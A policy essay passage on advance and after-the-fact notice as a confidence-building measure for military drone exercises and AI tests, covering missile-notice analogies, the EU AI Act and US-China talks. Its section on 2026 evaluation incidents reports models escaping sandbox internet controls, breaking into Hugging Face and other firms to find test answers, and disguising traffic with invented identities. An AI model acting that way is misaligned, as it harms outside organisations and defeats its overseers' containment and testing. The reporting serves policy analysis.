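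The drone notice needs more fields than the missile launch notice because the receiver can infer less from the type of weapon. An ICBM on a known path can do only one thing, while a drone boat can carry a camera, a torpedo or nothing at all, and it can change course at any time. The notice includes a field for radio information because, as Shugart points out, an uncrewed vessel may not be equipped to communicate on the usual frequencies.

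The last column draws on his CNAS report, which lists what outsiders can and cannot verify. Outsiders can see where an uncrewed system is, how it moves, what lights or markings it carries and sometimes whether it is armed. They cannot readily tell whether it is operating by itself or under remote control, how it would respond to an attack, or how many others are nearby. Ownership can also be uncertain, since the US Navy has hired a private company, Saildrone, to run uncrewed vessels in the Persian Gulf.

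### How the five conditions apply

A surface or air exercise in open waters meets the first of the five conditions that make notice useful for missiles fairly well. China would probably notice a dozen drone boats and their escorts in the Philippine Sea whether or not anyone announced them. Undersea drones are different because their value lies in staying hidden, and announcing them would reveal activity that the other side might never have detected.

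Near Taiwan, someone could quite easily mistake a drone exercise for an attack. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, can look much like a surveillance drone. Shugart stresses that in naval missile warfare the side that strikes effectively first tends to win, so a fleet that thinks it is under attack has a strong reason not to wait. But the fleet often has more time to respond than it would with an ICBM. A drone boat doing 20 knots needs five hours to cover 100 nautical miles, which leaves time for a telephone call, though small aircraft launched from a nearby ship might leave only minutes.

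The first difficulty is the requirement for a discrete, physically defined event. A missile launch happens at one moment, whereas navies operate drones every day, and a patrol can become an exercise without any visible change. "Autonomous" is even harder to define. Stokes notes that vehicles without crews range from those that do nothing on their own to those that choose targets and fire. The same boat may also switch between remote control and steering itself within a day.

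I would therefore drop autonomy from the definition.

An agreement could require notice of any exercise with, say, ten or more uncrewed vessels longer than ten metres, however they are steered. Inspectors could decide whether the rule applied without seeing any software. The rule would also cover many remotely steered craft that pose no new problem, which seems acceptable. The sample notice could keep its line on autonomy as a courtesy, but no obligation should depend on it.

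Other states could then check the area and dates, much as they can for missiles, but not the software. The fifth condition, that notice should reveal little, is harder to judge. Shugart warns that a rival may deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to see how it reacts and so learn about its programming. A notice giving the week and coordinates would make this easier. A rival might also seize the system, as China did with a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016.

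### Objections to the idea

Notice may be useful even if the important part of a system is software that outsiders cannot inspect. Horowitz and Scharre argue in their CNAS report that an agreement can regulate outward behaviour instead of code. Other countries can watch how a drone ship moves and judge whether it is following the rules. For example, anybody with a radar can check a commitment to stay two miles away from foreign ships.

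A drone's past behaviour is a good guide to everyday encounters, but a weaker one as the stakes rise. Another state can find out whether a drone will hold its fire under attack only by attacking it. The drone's owner can also change its behaviour overnight with new software, so a year of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it would be for a ship, whose habits depend on its crew's training. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that drones could use lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, but they acknowledge that nothing forces an owner to signal truthfully.

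I think a more serious problem is that an exercise is much better cover for an attack than a missile test. An attacker would lose the element of surprise by announcing a launch, but an announced exercise gives it a reason to have forces in place. In February 2022 Russia and Belarus held an announced exercise that was due to end on the 20th, and four days later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

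The made-up figures from the missile example show how much this matters. If attacks still make up 5% of cases and 99% of genuine exercises are still announced, but the attacker sends a false notice 60% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that an announced exercise hides an attack is (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95), or about 3%. Notice lowers the chance of an attack from 5% to about 3% here, compared with half a percent in the missile example.

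The outer limit in the sample notice is a partial remedy. Drones that cross it visibly break their owner's commitment, and the receiving side learns this before they arrive. The owner could still blame a software fault, which is more plausible for a drone boat than for an ICBM heading the wrong way. Shugart proposes that states tell each other when an uncrewed vehicle has "gone rogue". That would help an honest owner, but a dishonest one could send the same message to gain an hour before the other side responds.

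Sceptics can also point to China's record. The United States and China signed a consultation agreement on maritime safety in 1998 and a memorandum on safe encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet dangerous encounters have continued. Shugart answers that an agreement can limit the damage even when states break it. India and China had agreed to restrict their forces along their disputed border, and when their troops clashed in 2020 they fought mostly with fists and clubs. This is a fair point about rules that keep guns out of soldiers' hands, but it applies less well to notice, because a notice does not restrain anyone if it is never sent.

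Shugart himself adds that the agreement could make a crisis worse if one side treats a breach as a reason to escalate. Forgetting to give notice of a missile launch carries the same risk.

### Shugart's tabletop exercise

Shugart tested his measures in a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based wargame in which experts play the two sides. He designed it with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the exercise was set six years in the future, during a crisis in the South China Sea. The United States had sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. Shugart prepared options ranging from a statement by the United States alone to extensive negotiations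 with China.

The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke the agreement. Shugart told Breaking Defense that this would require little change, because the Americans would probably program their drones to behave that way in any case. A public declaration would also put some pressure on Beijing. Even if only one side's drones behave predictably, there is less confusion than if neither side's do.

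Shugart also reports, based on the exercise, that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. Either side might set them aside because drones are useful for showing resolve without killing anyone. He calls them a stabilising "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Something like this happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Rules that gave drones the same protection as crewed ships would remove this way of showing resolve.

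One game in which invited experts played through measures its organiser had drafted cannot show how real governments would act. The finding about crises is still credible, partly because it went against the organiser's own proposals. Missile launch notices are most useful in a severe crisis, when the receiving side has the most reason to suspect an attack, but Shugart expects the drone measures to lapse in such a crisis. He would also let either side suspend most of them at any time, whereas a party to the 1988 agreement has to give 12 months' notice before it leaves.

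He argues for going ahead because measures that work on ordinary days may prevent the collision that starts a crisis. That is plausible, but it makes them more like traffic rules than like launch notification. Unilateral adoption also works better for rules of behaviour than for notices. A navy can benefit from having its own drones follow such rules whatever the other side does, but if China sent no notices, American officers watching Chinese drones would know no more than before.

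### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have made more progress on AI in nuclear command than on drones. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the idea "an absolute no brainer" at the CNAS event that week.

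It still took Presidents Biden and Xi what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls a year of grinding diplomacy to agree, in November 2024, that humans would make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. The agreement involves no notices. It commits each side to something it presumably intended to do anyway, and neither can check whether the other is complying.

China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed. Before their next meeting, Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler urged Trump, in the same CNAS article, to extend the talks to conventional weapons. They gave the example of what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. They expected critics to object that any agreement would bind Washington more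 tightly than Beijing, and conceded that China had a poor record on earlier commitments, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. They replied that an exchange of views would promote responsible behaviour without limiting what American forces can do.

At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. They added an AI safety arrangement when they met in Washington in September, as Wu reported. Neither these steps nor the November agreements with Putin, as announced, appear to require either navy to give notice of exercises with drones. The planned memorandum on crisis communications would probably help most with a stray drone boat, provided that the other side answers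 the call.

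## Proposals for notice of major AI tests

Radar can detect a drone boat, but most AI tests happen inside data centres, where foreign governments cannot see them. "Major AI test" can mean a training run, which is the computation, often lasting months, that produces a model. It can also mean an evaluation, in which testers find out what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers, or a live trial of a military system that relies on AI, such as a pilotless fighter on a test range.

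Advance notice of such events between rival states has had few advocates. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the measures that participants chose:

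- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- public documents describing a model's uses and limits
- labels for AI-made content
- joint testing and tabletop exercises
- exchanges of datasets and evaluations

Advance notice of tests is not on the list, although the proceedings mention Cold War exchanges of data on troop movements.

A year later, some of the organisers came closer to proposing notice of AI tests. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out that Russia kept sending missile notices after it invaded Ukraine. They want something similar for AI, but with states exchanging the results of evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. That is almost the opposite of a launch notice, which gives no information about how the missile performs.

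In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas suggests legal reviews of weapons, talks between armed forces, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and shared advice on testing. She does not include advance notice either, and warns that existing measures may not be suitable templates for AI. The five conditions that make launch notices useful help to explain why these lists leave out advance notice.

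### Training runs

No early-warning system can detect the start of a training run, because a data center looks the same from outside when its chips switch from serving customers to training a model.

Monitoring data centres is a partial remedy. Satellite pictures show how large a site is, how much cooling equipment it has and roughly how much electricity it can draw, which is enough to estimate the largest run it could host. They do not show whether the chips are training a model or serving users, and a company can spread one run over several sites. Instruments attached to the chips could supply the missing information, but a rival would have to allow them inside its most valuable buildings. Russia and the United States never managed to open their joint warning centre, which would have been much less intrusive.

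A training run is also hard to mistake for an attack. Rivals fear the finished model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Among states that think this way, a notice might reassure a rival that a run was routine, but it would also give saboteurs the run's date and location.

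Even without sabotage, notice of a very large training run could reveal a lead, and a government that learned it was behind might tell its own developers to hurry. This worry is weak for a commercial run that the company has already publicized and strongest for a secret military run, which is the kind a rival would most want to know about.

Defining the event is easier because the computation used in every training run can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A treaty could require notice of any run above a fixed total. Developers would know in advance whether a run would exceed it because they have to reserve the chips.

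The total computation used in a training run is a poor measure of danger, though. A small run that teaches an existing model to find software flaws may matter more to a rival than a huge one that produces a better translator. Shoker and colleagues argued in 2023 that better algorithms and the retraining of finished models would keep hardware controls from preventing misuse. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No existing instrument can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones as reliably.

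### The European duty to notify

The European Union already uses a computing threshold to trigger notice, although companies give that notice to a regulator. The EU's AI Act has a special class for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will.

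Unlike the launch agreement, the law sets no minimum period of warning. As a rough calculation, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a modest figure for a current AI chip. A data centre with 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and one with 100,000 would take just under three days. A company that decided on such a run at short notice could therefore cross the threshold before its two weeks to notify were up, though one that planned the run months ahead would have to notify sooner, often before the run began.

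The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but left this duty in place.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold may still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, or designate one that nobody reported. The 1988 agreement needs no such procedure, because there is seldom doubt about whether a missile is an ICBM.

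The European Commission has nothing like a radar to check a company's notice, but it makes up for this with its power to demand evidence and fine companies that want to sell in Europe. It must also protect trade secrets, and it isn't competing with the company to build a better model. If Beijing received a notice from Washington, it would have none of these powers. It could only decide whether to believe the notice, and it might use the information to plan its own next run.

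Companies would still need to report their training runs to the government first, because Washington cannot announce runs that it does not know about. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European reporting duty excludes purely military systems and probably does not cover a model that the developer keeps for internal research.

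### Live trials of military AI

Notice works better for live trials, because other countries can usually observe them. A pilotless fighter needs airspace, foreign radars can track it, and its trial has set start and end dates. Another country's forces could mistake a nearby trial for an attack.

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states should draw on the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The document requires at least 42 days' notice of large military exercises, defined by numbers of troops and heavy weapons. Many AI trials would fall below those thresholds, because a trial of an air force's most advanced system may involve one aircraft and a dozen engineers.

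Outsiders could check the vehicle's movements but not its software, as with a drone exercise, so in practice a notice would cover only the vehicle. Military testers may not want to disclose even that, since a rival that knows the date can send a ship to record the signals. Trials of AI that advises commanders or selects targets may take place entirely on computers, where they are as invisible to outsiders as training runs.

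### What happens when states announce only half

Any notice scheme for AI tests would probably have patchy coverage, because companies run most of the tests and governments would leave out secret programmes. The declarations that states make under the Biological Weapons Convention are a discouraging precedent. Puscas reports that these have been scant and inconsistent, partly because governments lack trained staff but mainly because they lack the will. Some governments also submit wrong information because their agencies have not coordinated.

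To see the effect of patchy coverage in the made-up missile example, suppose that states announce only half of their harmless tests instead of 99%. As before, 5% of suspicious events are attacks, and an attacker sends a false notice 10% of the time.

| | States announce 99% of tests | States announce 50% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an announced event is an attack | about 0.5% | about 1% |
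| Chance that an unannounced event is an attack | about 83% | about 9% |

For an announced event, the new figure is (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.95), or about 1%. For an unannounced one, it is (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.95), or about 9%.

A notice still reassures the side that gets it, but the absence of one is now only weak evidence of an attack. Out of 10,000 events, there are 450 unannounced attacks and 4,750 unannounced tests, instead of 95. With no notification scheme, an officer would put the chance of an attack at 5%, and learning that an event was unannounced raises that only to 9%.

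### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In 2026 several models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, testers ask a model to break into a made-up target, often with some of the model's safeguards switched off, to learn how much damage a criminal could do with the model. In July OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a fuller timeline.

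The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, and the company later found a fourth. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's models broke into three companies. Both Anthropic's and Google's cases involved an outside testing firm, Irregular, and models that were connected to the internet by mistake.

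The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave its models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, but it found no resulting harm.

| Tester | Activity in outside systems | Tester learned of it | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From about 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
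| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September |
| Google, three incidents | May | Late July, according to Irregular | Date not public |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub by 4 August |

Advance notice would have done little for Hugging Face. A launch notice gives an impact area, but OpenAI could not have named one, because it expected the test to stay inside its own machines. If OpenAI had foreseen the break-in well enough to warn Hugging Face, it could have prevented it. A general warning that cybersecurity tests were in progress would have helped little either, because large developers run such tests all the time. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Making sure that test environments are cut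 off is a better use of effort than announcing the tests.

AISI could at least have given notice, because it knew that its models would be online. It could have told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, when the tests would run and whom to call. Even then, GitHub might not have linked the activity to the tests, since one model disguised the origin of its traffic and invented identities for itself.

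Prompt notice after the event was more useful. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own models to it until four days later. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing, so without being told they might never have known they had something to repair.

India took two days to admit firing a stray missile into Pakistan. The AI developers' delays came mainly from discovering incidents late. Anthropic began telling those affected three days after it found the first incidents, but by then the earliest were about three months old. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the breach.

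In late May, one OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet without permission during training runs, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. In much the same way, Moscow did not pass Norway's 1995 notice on to the people who needed it. The OpenAI episode also shows that a training run can occasionally affect the world outside the data centre.

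### Notice after an accident

Suppose a model in an American test broke into a hospital's network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators would find a skilled intrusion from American computers and have good reason to suspect an intelligence agency. A message from Washington within a day could give the time of the break-in, the systems affected, confirmation that the test had stopped, and the phone number of an engineer who could help.

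A message telling a hospital that an intrusion came from an AI test that went out of control meets most of the conditions that advance notice of AI tests fails to meet. The intrusion is a particular event that looks like an attack, and the hospital can check the message against its own records. The tester reveals little that the hospital could not find out itself, except the embarrassing fact that it lost control of the test. The weakness is that a hacker who has stolen the hospital's files loses nothing by falsely calling the theft a failed test.

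Shoker and colleagues offered a partial answer in 2024. If a developer has already disclosed a system's weaknesses, others will more readily believe a later claim that one of them caused an accident. Outside review also helps. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its incident, and Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its records. Beijing might not trust American reviewers, but it could compare their findings with what Chinese investigators saw.

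The 2023 workshop's list already included incident sharing. OpenAI co-hosted that workshop and Hugging Face staff took part, three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The participants did not settle what should count as an incident or how to ensure reports were accurate. At a UNIDIR meeting in May 2024, government delegates also raised incident reporting and some way to signal that a system had behaved unexpectedly. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, calls for incident notification protocols between states, notably the United States and China.

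UNIDIR's more recent work is broader. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025) sets out a ten-step road map for national and international governance. In 2026, UNIDIR staff discussed good practice in confidence-building with Tsinghua University's CISS, which runs unofficial US–China talks (UNIDIR, 2026). The UN Secretary-General has also asked the institute's trustees to reflect on confidence-building measures during 2026 and 2027 (UNIDIR, 2026). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) notes that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. None of these efforts has yet produced an agreed form of notice.

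The United States and China have gone further, at least on paper. Before the September summit, their officials discussed giving each other early warning of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu reported. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House's version says "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese version says "AI incidents". Neither announcement defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names the office that would receive reports.
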